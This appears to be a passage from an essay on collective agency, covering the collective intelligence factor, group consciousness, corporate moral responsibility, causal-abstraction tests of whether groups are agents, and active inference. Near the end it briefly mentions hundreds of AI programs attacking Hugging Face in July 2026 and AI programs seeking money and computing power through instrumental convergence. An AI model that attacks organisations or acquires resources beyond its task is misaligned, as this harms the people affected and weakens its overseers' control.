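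Animal groups often fall between these cases and the ants. Shoals of zebrafish learned which arm of a maze held a reward, and most shoals used landmarks to find it. When researchers tested the same fish alone, only half used landmarks, while the others had learned to make a fixed turn. Homing pigeons flying alone eventually stop improving their routes, but Biro and colleagues report that adding a partner that doesn't know the area lets the pair find a straighter route.

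We can find out where a company stores what it has learned by looking at what happens when people leave. If new clerks process orders as fast as the old ones because the company has rewritten its procedures, the company has retained what it learned. If processing slows to its former pace when three experienced clerks resign, it was the clerks who had learned to work faster.

### One factor behind many group tasks

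People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single score called general intelligence, or g. They obtain it by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that would account for the correlations among many tests. The first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in people's test results.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called c, in two studies with 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks that included brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making a moral judgment, planning a shopping trip and typing, then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader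 range of tasks, then worked on an architectural design problem.

One factor, c, accounted for 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, compared with 18% and 20% for the next factor. In the first study, a group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its performance at checkers, while its members' average intelligence correlated at 0.18. Across both studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the highest-scoring member.

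The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. If five tasks had nothing in common, each of the five possible factors would still account for 20%. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for

(1 + 4r)/5

of the variance. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which gives 42%. So the groups that did well on one task had a modest tendency to do well on the others. The low correlation with members' intelligence in that study also needs some caution, because with 40 groups a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant.

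Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance in many of the tasks. They also suspected that two artefacts had inflated the correlations between tasks. The data were clustered, and differences between clusters can make unrelated tasks look related. Some participants also seem to have made little effort. If one group in ten hardly tried and scored two standard deviations below the rest on every task, any two otherwise unrelated tasks would have a correlation of about 0.26, almost as high as the average in Woolley and colleagues' first study. This calculation doesn't show that low effort caused the correlations in that study, only that a small share of low-effort groups could have such an effect.

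Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to these criticisms in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*. They found a robust general factor that also predicted performance on other tasks, and reported that how members worked together mattered more to this factor than their individual skill.

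A larger dataset makes a chance result less likely, but it can't replace confirmation by other laboratories. *g versus c* reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated co-authors had reproduced the factor, whereas every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Only seven of the samples were independent, so the difference may come from the choice of tasks or the way researchers ran the sessions. But Woolley also co-wrote the 2021 analysis, so it can't remove the doubt about independent replication. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and found strong support for a more complicated, three-factor structure.

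Researchers also disagree about why some groups do better. Woolley and colleagues reported that c was higher in groups that included more women, took more equal turns in conversation, or had members who were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. *High-performing teams* found no significant relationship with any of these factors, but found a moderate one with members' conscientiousness.

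Even if c holds up, it resembles individual intelligence only in its pattern of correlations. A manager could use that pattern to predict a team's performance on one task from its performance on others, but it wouldn't identify the cause, which psychologists still dispute even for individuals. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor appears even without a single general ability if different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Group tasks may overlap in the same way, because most of them require people to talk, take turns and pay attention.

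The factor also compares groups with one another, not with their members, so a team could have the highest c in a sample and still do worse than its best member working alone. O'Bryan, Beier and Salas (2020), in *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence*, prefer an older definition, under which a group is collectively intelligent if interaction between its members makes it perform better than individuals do. They also point out that research on teams has mostly found correlations, whereas biologists can often identify which individual behaviour produces the group's result.

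### Reaching the same goal by different means

McMillen and Levin use a much broader definition from the psychologist William James: intelligence is the degree to which a system can reach the same goal by different means. A bar magnet moves towards another magnet but stops if an obstacle blocks the direct path, whereas an intelligent system looks for a way round. For example, tadpoles whose facial organs are in the wrong places still become normal frogs, because the organs move along new paths until they are close to where they should be.

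A supermarket chain that expands abroad because a regulator has blocked its growth at home has some intelligence in this sense. The *Pheidole* colony that keeps its ratio of soldiers to workers steady has less, because it always uses the same chemical signal.

The definition seems too broad. If a landslide blocks a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point and reaches the sea by a different route, but nobody would call the river intelligent. McMillen and Levin anticipate the complaint that they are misusing the word, and answer that a claim of intelligence has to be supported by experiments and should help us predict or control the system, or lead to new discoveries. The claim fails this test for the river because we can predict its new route from a map of the terrain, and saying that it wants to reach the sea adds nothing. The claim does better for the tadpole because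 someone who knows what a normal frog looks like can predict the final arrangement of the face without working out each organ's path.

This answer excludes the river only by adding a test of usefulness to James's definition, so quoting the definition alone does not show that a company or a market is intelligent. Anyone making that claim needs to say what the goal is, how they identified it before seeing the result, and which obstacles the system has overcome. Passing the test would imply little about other features of agency. McMillen and Levin say they are making no claims about experience and are not suggesting that cells have mental abilities to the same degree as people.

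### Whether a country could have experiences

In its most disputed sense, being aware means having experiences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that many of his colleagues ought to believe in group awareness. His argument starts from materialism, the view that everything consists of matter. On this view, any creature that has experiences has them because of how its material parts are organised.

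1. Materialists generally accept that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence.
2. They should also accept that aliens who behave much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently. Denying this would be a prejudice in favour of life on Earth.
3. Such aliens might have parts that are spread out in space. Schwitzgebel imagines creatures with detachable limbs that think together by exchanging light signals, and others that have colonies of insects in their heads where we have neurons.
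4. The United States is also spread out in space, and its parts exchange enormous amounts of information. It responds to threats and opportunities and keeps track of its own condition, at least as cleverly as a rabbit does. Its army, for example, goes round a mountain and does not march into it.
5. The United States therefore has the kinds of properties that materialists usually associate with consciousness, and they should conclude that it is probably conscious.

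Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can take the argument as a reason to doubt materialism or a step in the reasoning. A materialist might, for instance, propose that nothing conscious can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel answers with a case adapted from Ned Block, in which tiny conscious beings gradually take over the work of the particles in your body. You would talk and act as before, and it is hard to believe you would stop feeling anything just because your new parts could feel.

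Christian List thinks companies and states are real agents, but in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) he tentatively argues that they have no experiences. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system works as one whole. Roughly, we imagine cutting the system in two where the connections matter least, and ask how much this would change the way its present state depends on its past and shapes its future. Dividing a waking brain would change a great deal, but if we cut the links between two departments of a company, much of what happens in each would continue as before.

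According to the theory, when systems that could be conscious overlap, only the one with the highest Φ has experiences. An employee's brain is presumably far more integrated than the company she works for, so the theory implies that she is conscious and the company is not.

Schwitzgebel and List disagree about whether a whole can have experiences of its own when its parts are more integrated than it is. List, following Tononi, denies that it can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason for materialists to deny this. They could therefore agree about everything that happens in the United States and still disagree about whether the country is conscious.

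Neither position has strong evidence behind it. Integrated information theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, let alone for a company. The rule about the highest Φ also has a strange consequence. If communications between a country's citizens gradually improved, all the citizens would lose consciousness as soon as the country became slightly more integrated than any of their brains, although their behaviour might hardly change.

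Schwitzgebel's argument has a different weakness. He lists likenesses between rabbits and countries but cannot supply the vertical, causal relation in Hesse's table, because nobody knows which features of a rabbit cause its experiences. The likenesses may be relevant, or as irrelevant as the logical properties that swans share with line segments.

We can usually predict what a group will do without asking whether it feels anything. A journalist who writes that a nation grieved probably means that many of its citizens did, and we can check that with a survey. Whether a group has feelings matters more when we decide what we owe it. List concludes that if a company feels nothing, we have no reason to protect it for its own sake, so its rights should depend on what they do for people.

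### The case for and against blaming a company

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can be morally responsible, though it may seem odd to blame a company if it has no experiences. He started from what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, made up of its organisational chart and decision-making rules. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* summarises the argument, this structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation.

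French describes three executives deciding whether Gulf Oil will join a uranium cartel. Each may vote for private reasons. But if they follow the company's procedure and the result fits its established policy, French thinks we can correctly describe the same event as Gulf Oil joining the cartel for reasons of its own.

H. D. Lewis rejected group guilt in *Collective Responsibility* (1948), when people were debating whether the German people as a whole were responsible for the crimes of the Second World War. He held that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. He thought respect for individuals requires us to judge each of them by their own acts, so talk of a guilty group is at most shorthand for the guilt of particular members.

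This argument is strong against blaming a whole nation, since its members include children and people who resisted, but weaker against French, who blames the corporation without blaming everyone in it. The philosopher Virginia Held also argued that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, whereas a random collection of people can be responsible only in special cases, such as when it fails to do something that any reasonable person would see was needed. Punishing a company may still hurt innocent people, for example if a fine leads to job losses. That is a reason to choose the penalty carefully, but it does not show that the company is blameless, just as a parent can be guilty even though imprisoning them would hurt their children.

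Manuel Velasquez objected to views like French's, arguing that actions always begin with a company's members and that the company only carries out and shapes what they intend. He later added that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in a conscious mind, so a company can have them only in an as-if sense. If this is right, and List is right that groups have no experiences, then companies cannot be morally responsible.

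List and Pettit reject that conclusion because they do not think that responsibility requires experience. In *Group Agency* (2011) they set three conditions for holding any agent responsible:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence needed to judge its options morally.
3. It has the control needed to choose between them.

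A company can meet the second condition if its members can raise moral questions and its procedures let it judge them. The third condition is harder to meet, because whatever a company does, some person has to do it. List and Pettit reply that control can exist at two levels. When boiling water cracks a closed flask, a particular molecule may trigger the break, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company can organise its work so that if one employee does not do something, another will. The employee is then responsible for doing it, and the company for making sure somebody would.

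Wells Fargo seems to meet all three conditions. Its sales targets encouraged staff to open accounts that customers had not authorised, so keeping the targets was a morally significant choice. The bank had evidence of the problem, because it kept dismissing staff for opening these accounts, and it could have changed the targets. A market whose falling prices ruin a town does not meet the conditions, because it has no procedure for judging whether the fall is fair and nobody can present it with an argument.

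People who share Velasquez's view can reply that blame is supposed to make a wrongdoer feel guilty, and that a company without experiences cannot feel guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that companies can have states that function as guilt does. For instance, a company might acknowledge its fault, compensate the victims and change the rules that led to the harm. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose of blame. A company that feels nothing is the wrong target if we want the wrongdoer to suffer, but a well-organised company can still explain what it did and improve its conduct, if that is what we want from blame.

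### What a statute can and cannot grant

Legal questions about a group can be settled before the philosophical ones. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes legal personhood as a status that allows something to have rights and duties, and distinguishes it from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn, for example, is a legal person but cannot sign a contract.

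A legislature can grant legal personality to almost anything. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human representatives to act in its name. The statute changed who can go to court on the river's behalf, but the river cannot understand reasons or make decisions. An entity can therefore be a legal person without the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

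| | Legal person? | Meets List and Pettit's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent adult | yes | yes |
| Newborn baby | yes | no |
| Whanganui River | yes, since 2017 | no |
| Company with a working board | yes | yes, on their view |
| Company that exists only to hold a bank account | yes | probably not |
| Unincorporated club with a committee | not in English law | possibly |
| Crowd in a street | no | no |

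Legal liability can also be narrower than moral blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company failed in 1990 because English law required at least one of its senior people to be guilty of the offence, and the judge found too little evidence against any of them.

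Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which a company can be convicted if the way it organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The Act changed what courts can do to such a company, but not whether the ferry company deserved moral blame in 1987. That depends on what the company knew and could have done. Its captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had refused.

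A statute can give people a reason to build understanding and control in a company, even though it cannot create them by declaring that the company has them. List and Pettit compare this with parents treating a teenager as responsible partly to help her become so. A ferry company that may be prosecuted for how it organises its work has a reason to make sure the next captain's warning reaches someone who can act on it.

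## Testing the agent model against rival explanations

The threat of prosecution will make a ferry company safer only if the company responds to threats roughly as an agent would. We can test whether it does by comparing how well the agent description and a simpler one predict its behaviour, although people who think an agent must maintain itself would want more than successful prediction. The comparison is difficult because it is easy to describe an agent so loosely that no behaviour could count against the description.

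### Goals that rule nothing out

Economists and computer scientists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. A rational agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Suppose a stone is called an agent whose utility function gives every outcome a 5. Nothing else it could do would be better, so it counts as perfectly rational whatever it does. The same description fits a market or a traffic jam. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that such a description makes no false predictions only because it doesn't predict anything of substance.

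They therefore define a non-trivial agent by two conditions. Its policy, the rule by which it acts on what it observes, must be the best one for its utility function in every context, and must differ between at least two contexts. A context is the way everything else works, including other people's policies and the effects of each action. This definition is stricter than the one used so far. A thermostat fails the second condition because it would still switch on in the cold if someone wired it to a cooler.

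The second condition doesn't fully solve the problem, since a policy can meet it by changing in ways the goal doesn't explain. A clerk who adopts an arbitrary new routine whenever his office changes its rules would still count as a non-trivial agent with a utility function that gives every outcome a 5. Anyone who uses the definition should therefore also name a goal that some behaviour would fail to serve, preferably before observing the behaviour.

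### Comparing a model of the parts with a model of the whole

Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to test whether a group is an agent. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a low-level one if it is simpler but still correctly predicts the effects of changes to the low-level system. For a company, the test would have five steps.

1. Model the parts. Write down what each manager wants, what she knows and what she can do.
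2. Propose a whole with a goal, such as a single agent that wants growth.
3. Map the parts to the whole. One mapping, τ, translates what the managers do into what the company does, for example by adding up the shops they open. Another, ω, translates changes to the managers into changes to the company. A cut in their bonuses might become a weaker desire for growth.
4. Intervene. Cut the bonuses, and find out what the managers then do. Make the corresponding change to the model of the whole, and work out what the single agent would do.
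5. Compare the outcomes.

The company counts as an agent with this goal if

P_parts(τ(V); y) = P_whole(V*; ω(y)).

V stands for everything that happens among the parts, V* for everything that happens in the model of the whole, and y for the change made to the parts. On the left, we change the parts and translate the result, while on the right, we translate the change and use the model of the whole to get the result. Both sides must give the same probabilities for every change the mapping covers, and when we change nothing. If the parts could settle in more than one way, the model of the whole must allow the same possibilities.

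Parts that share a goal can still fail this test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that we can apply to a company with two offices, each of which chooses between old and new software. Both offices gain 2 if they both use the new software, 1 if they both use the old, and nothing if their choices differ. If each office makes the best reply to the other's choice, both may adopt the new software, but both may also keep the old, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both offices would always pick the new software, so the agent model wrongly rules out the case where both keep the old. The model would be correct if each office chose on the assumption that the other would adapt. Whether the offices behave as one agent therefore depends on how they take each other into account, as well as on their shared goal.

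### An actor and a critic

Conversely, parts that don't share the whole's goal can still make up an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an actor-critic system, a computer program that learns from rewards. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the whole system's goal of getting reward.

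Suppose action A brings a reward 30% of the time and action B 60% of the time. An accurate critic predicts these rates, so the actor chooses B. If someone changes the environment so that A brings the reward 80% of the time, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we could treat the actor and critic as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved this equivalence for a simple version with one decision.

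This matters when we ask what the system has an incentive to influence. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the part of the environment that determines the reward, even though the system as a whole does. A company could work the same way if its forecaster were paid for accuracy and its planner for choosing the projects with the highest forecast profits. The company would tend to pick the most profitable projects although nobody was paid for profit.

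The proof doesn't cover changes to the critic, because the critic has no counterpart in the model of the whole. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always rated A higher than B, the actor would choose A even when B gave more reward, which a single agent seeking reward would not do. The proof also assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. Anyone who says that a group acts as one agent should therefore specify which changes the claim covers.

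Jørgensen and colleagues also describe a case where no non-trivial agent can appear at the higher level. Here, each part follows a policy that would stay the same whatever happened to the rest of the system. Grouping such parts can't produce a whole that adapts its policy, provided that the description of the whole distinguishes every situation that the parts can distinguish.

We need the proviso because a vague description can make a fixed policy look like an adaptable one. Suppose a row of vending machines always charges 2 euros for a drink on hot days and 1 euro on cold days. Someone who records only the prices will see the average rise in a hot summer, and may conclude that the machines are raising their prices to make more money. If they also record the weather, they will see that the rule never changes.

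### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To measure how closely a group resembles a single agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the world total. The first term is her benefit from pollution, the second makes extra pollution less and less worthwhile to her, and the third is the harm from the world total. The numbers a, b and d differed between citizens. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences by lowering a by a different amount for each person, as a tax might do.

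At the low level, they worked out a Nash equilibrium among the citizens, which is a situation where nobody could do better by changing only her own choice. At the high level, each country was a single agent with a utility function of the same form, but with its own numbers A, B and D. Such an agent chooses

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

A country with a D/B of 0.4, for example, would pollute 0.4 units less for every extra unit of world pollution. The question was whether these five agents would respond to the taxes as the countries made up of voters did.

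The answer depended on the voting rule. Under the first rule, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences and the level with the highest total utility wins. Payments make it best for everyone to be honest. Suppose three neighbours must choose between a tree and a lamp. The tree is worth 50 euros to Carla, and the lamp is worth 20 euros to each of the other two. The tree wins by 50 to 40, and Carla pays 40 euros, which is what her choice costs the others. If the tree were worth only 30 euros to her, she could still win by claiming it was worth 50, but she would pay 40 euros for something worth 30.

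Median voting selects the middle of the citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, each country picks one citizen at random and follows her preferences.

The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without taxes.

| Voting rule | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline |
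|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

If we set each of the citizens' numbers to the middle of its range, world pollution under VCG without taxes is about 8.3 units. The agent model's error is less than 1% of this, and the baseline's is about 15%.

The agent model was bound to do well under VCG. Adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, so a country that maximises the total is the kind of agent the model describes. The small remaining error comes from how the researchers estimated the agents' parameters. Median voting doesn't guarantee a good fit, but a country will behave like its median voter as long as the same person stays in the middle. The error is probably larger under median voting because a tax can make someone with slightly different preferences the median voter.

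The agent model fails under a random dictator because the taxes don't determine who will be chosen. The same taxes can lead to high or low pollution, depending on how much the dictator cares about the environment. In every trial, each country follows one person's consistent goals, but that person changes from trial to trial. The failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, since no model could accurately predict these results from the taxes alone.

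### Whether the countries' goals were needed

The baseline is a weak rival because it assumes that taxes have no effect. Any model that learned roughly how much taxes reduce pollution would beat it, whether or not it included goals. Under VCG, each country's pollution is a linear function of the total tax in each of the five countries, so an ordinary regression on these five totals could predict it exactly.

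To show that the countries' goals help us predict something, the researchers would have to compare the agent model with such a regression in a new situation. For example, they could fix one country's pollution by treaty and see how the others respond. The agent model predicts that each of the others should follow its own formula for q, but a regression on the taxes can't predict their response because its data contain no information about the effect of a treaty. Jørgensen and colleagues mention answering such questions as a possible benefit of agent models, but their reported test used new taxes drawn the same way as the training taxes.

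The mapping from citizens to countries is also very flexible. It is a neural network that takes in the tax on every citizen and produces one number, A/B, for each country. The researchers trained it on 1,000 sets of taxes and tested it on 500 others. Rearranging the formula for q gives

A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q),

so whatever pollution levels occur, some value of A/B will fit them perfectly. The network could thus fit many different relations between taxes and pollution, including ones that have nothing to do with goals. Its success on new taxes shows that the relation was regular enough to learn, but not that the countries were pursuing anything.

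Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this kind of freedom can make causal abstraction meaningless. They studied attempts to show that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if any translation between the two is allowed. They even found perfect translations for language models with random weights, which had never learned the algorithm's task. Their theorem is about neural networks, not votes, but it is a good reason to distrust any match that depends on an unrestricted mapping.

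One solution is to allow only simple translations, but researchers disagree about which ones are simple enough. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), neuroscientists commonly use linear mappings, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Some consider even these too permissive. Others have trained small networks that store information in a clearly non-linear way, which a linear mapping would miss. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right restriction depends on the context.

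For a real group, it is safest to write down the mapping before collecting the data. A researcher studying a supermarket chain might state in advance that halving the expansion bonus halves the chain's desire for new shops, and then check whether the number of openings fits. If she estimates that desire from the openings themselves, a match is very little evidence for the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe their simulation as an illustration, and they chose simple assumptions over realistic ones. They knew every citizen's preferences and assumed that everyone responded rationally. Someone who studies a real company doesn't know what its members prefer or whether they respond rationally, and can rarely change managers' pay as an experiment. The simulation therefore shows how to carry out the test, but it is not evidence that any actual country or company is an agent.

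### Active inference and Markov blankets

Jørgensen and colleagues' framework can apply to a group of any size, but we have to supply a new model for each one. Other theorists want a single theory that describes cells, animals and societies in the same terms. The best-known attempt is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed from a theory of the brain. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan interviewed a researcher who studies systems of people and AI programs and is sympathetic to the idea.

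On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to reduce its errors. Kulveit gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea but isn't. The brain can either correct the prediction or make it true by moving the hand. Preferences are predictions that evolution has fixed, so a cold person does something to get warm rather than simply learning to expect a lower body temperature. Kulveit says neuroscientists now largely accept that the brain predicts its sensory input but disagree about whether the same machinery also controls action.

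Friston's free energy principle extends these ideas to all living things. *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* describes extensions to groups, including a model by Kaufmann and colleagues in which the local behaviour of individuals aligns with the behaviour of the whole. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) also relates models of a group to models of its members.

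In these terms, a company that wants growth has a fixed prediction that it will grow, and acts to make it true. This rewording doesn't make the claim easier to test. If we can choose the prediction after seeing what the company does, we can make almost any behaviour fit, much as we can with a constant utility function.

Supporters of the free energy principle define a system's boundary with a Markov blanket, an idea from statistics. A set of variables is a Markov blanket between the inside and the outside of a system if

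P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside by studying the inside. For a cell, the blanket might describe the state of its membrane.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that people have confused a statistical tool with a physical boundary. They call the tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposed boundary a "Friston blanket". In a game of snakes and ladders, for example, once we know a counter's present position, its earlier positions don't help us predict where it will go next. The present position is therefore a Markov blanket between the counter's past and its future, but it isn't a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the mathematics, however successful, can't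 show where an agent ends without further philosophical premises.

Their critics think the contrast is too sharp. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two blankets are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that we can use the theory as a modelling tool without claiming that blankets are real. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, suggest starting with such a model and gradually adding claims about actual mechanisms, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. This seems sensible, but it partly concedes the objection, because we would then need evidence about the mechanisms, not just the blanket, to show that the boundary is real.

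Blankets may also be hard to find in living things. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the common assumption that a system whose inside and outside have no direct connections will also have a statistical blanket. The doubt applies to systems out of equilibrium, which include all organisms because they constantly take in energy. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) observes that researchers have paid much less attention to how to discover blankets from data. It also maintains that things whose material is constantly replaced, such as flames and living creatures, can have one. If a flame can have a Markov blanket, finding one around a company would not show that the company is an agent.

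*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) raises a problem that matters more for testing. It argues that a loose definition of blankets obscures the difference between observing a system and intervening in it. For instance, we might observe that asking a department's staff about next year's sales adds nothing to what we learn from its reports, but still not know how changing the reports would affect sales.

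Kulveit is not sure that the free energy principle can explain as much as its supporters hope, and he says the mathematics is unfinished. But he doesn't regard this as strong evidence that the theory is wrong, and compares the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still working out which of their formulations were equivalent.

### Agents made of agents

Kulveit proposes a theory of hierarchical agency, which would describe agents made up of other agents. In his view, game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two companies, but we have nothing as good for the relation between a company and its employees. He wants the whole and its parts to be the same kind of mathematical object, so that a company can have goals for its employees and employees can have goals for the company.

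One of Kulveit's examples is a cult. Its members may sincerely approve of everything they do for it, so a model that compares only their goals with the cult's shows no conflict. Yet Kulveit thinks they have lost some of their agency to the cult. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging gives the members more power to do what they want.

He finds that existing theories cover only part of this. Social choice theory describes how votes combine into a decision, but the result is usually something like a contract, not another agent. A market and its traders influence each other, but the traders interact only through offers to buy and sell, whereas employees also persuade, advise and train one another. Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, don't give the agent any goals, so they can't express a statement like "the company wants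 its employees to be more loyal".

Jørgensen and colleagues' framework meets one of Kulveit's requirements by describing parts and wholes with the same kind of model. But it allows each variable of the low-level system to belong to only one variable of the high-level model. The statement about loyalty needs an employee's decisions to be both part of the company's decisions and part of what the company tries to influence, and the framework allows only one of these.

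One respondent to Kulveit agreed that we need to know when a group counts as a single agent, but doubted that a hierarchy of levels is the best way to approach the question. The respondent instead proposed a simple test, under which we can attribute a goal to someone if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make their decision the single best one. This excludes a constant utility function, because it makes every decision equally good.

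The reply applied the test to two players who can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. If both toss, each may have a good reason, such as a fear that the other will exploit a predictable choice. But the pair can't have tossed to serve a shared goal. Two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, and choosing the best result directly would always serve a shared goal at least as well. If both choose heads, we can attribute a goal to the pair as well as to each player.

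The test shows that a group of agents may not be an agent, but it rules out little, because we can still invent a goal to suit almost any definite choice, for example by saying that the pair wanted two heads. Filan told Kulveit that he was not sure that a human mind consists of smaller agents, which is one of the cases the theory is supposed to cover. Kulveit says that no existing theory meets his requirements, so hierarchical agency is at present more a list of things to explain than a rival to other models.

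### An ant colony as a market and as an organism

People have described a foraging ant colony both as a market and as an organism. In the market description, the scent on a trail works like a price. Workers join strong trails, which show that food is plentiful, and leave weak ones. In the organism description, the colony adjusts its foraging to its needs, as an animal eats when it is hungry and stops when it is full.

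To compare the market model of a colony with the organism model, we need a single measurement for which they predict different results. The market model explains how workers divide themselves between two patches of food, and the organism model explains how much food the colony collects. Both sound convincing, but because they explain different things, their successes don't tell us which is better.

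Suppose a biologist fills a colony's food stores overnight without touching the patches or the trails, then counts the ants that leave the nest in the next hour. On an ordinary day, 200 leave. If only the trails matter, as in the simplest market model, 200 should leave again. If the colony behaves like an animal that has just eaten its fill, far fewer should leave. The biologist should also include a model with no goals or prices, in which each ant leaves only after meeting enough returning foragers that hand over their food quickly. This model also predicts a fall, because returning foragers would find it harder to unload when the stores are full. The following numbers are invented and assume that 120 ants leave.

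| Model | Predicted number of ants | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 200 | 80 |
| Market with trails as prices | 200 | 80 |
| Organism that forages until full | 110 | 10 |
| Individual ants with a fixed rule | 130 | 10 |

With these results, the organism model would beat the simple market model, which does no better than repeating yesterday's count, but would only equal the model of individual ants. The biologist might still prefer the organism model because she can use it to predict the fall from the state of the stores without tracking any ants. If she wanted to know what would happen when ants can't meet at the entrance, she would need the model of individual ants.

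A supporter of the market model could reply that demand falls when the stores are full, so the price of food should fall too. This is reasonable economics, but it changes the model after the result is known. Because the trails are as strong as before, the supporter has to identify something else in the colony that corresponds to the lower price. They then have to predict a new measurement, such as how quickly foraging recovers when the biologist removes half of the stored food. If both models predict the same recovery speed, that experiment can't distinguish them either.

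## Two disputed cases: companies as artificial intelligences, and many AI agents as one

Two of the most disputed claims about collectives are that companies are already artificial intelligences with goals of their own, and that hundreds of AI programs that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 acted as a single agent. These systems are much harder to experiment on than an ant colony, where a biologist can fill the food stores overnight and count the ants in the morning.

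### Stross's slow AIs

In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk he gave in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described companies as old and very slow artificial intelligences. He compared them with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within its reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Boing Boing (2017) summarised his view as being that companies are machines people designed to pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration.

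The best version of the argument has four steps.

1. People create a company by an act of law, so it is artificial, and it can outlive everyone who works for it.
2. Whatever its founders set it up to do, it has to make money, much as a mammal has to breathe. If it doesn't, it goes bankrupt or a rival buys it, so companies with very different purposes end up behaving alike.
3. A company can replace anyone who gets in the way of this, including its chief executive.
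4. It can therefore do harm that none of its people want, such as heating the planet on which its own shareholders live.

The second step matters most because it gives a cause. AI theorists expect something similar of AI programs, which they call instrumental convergence. Programs with very different goals would all have reason to acquire money and computing power, since these help with almost anything. But the match is loose, because competition removes unprofitable companies even if nobody in the surviving ones planned ahead. An AI program would pursue money because it had calculated that money was useful, or because its training had rewarded it for doing so. Without either cause, it might never pursue money.

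Whether companies are literally artificial intelligences depends on what the term means. If it means a computer program, a company isn't one, however many programs it uses. If it means anything people have built that pursues goals intelligently, companies qualify, but so do universities and football clubs. The more interesting claim is that a company behaves as if it were a powerful AI program with a badly chosen goal.

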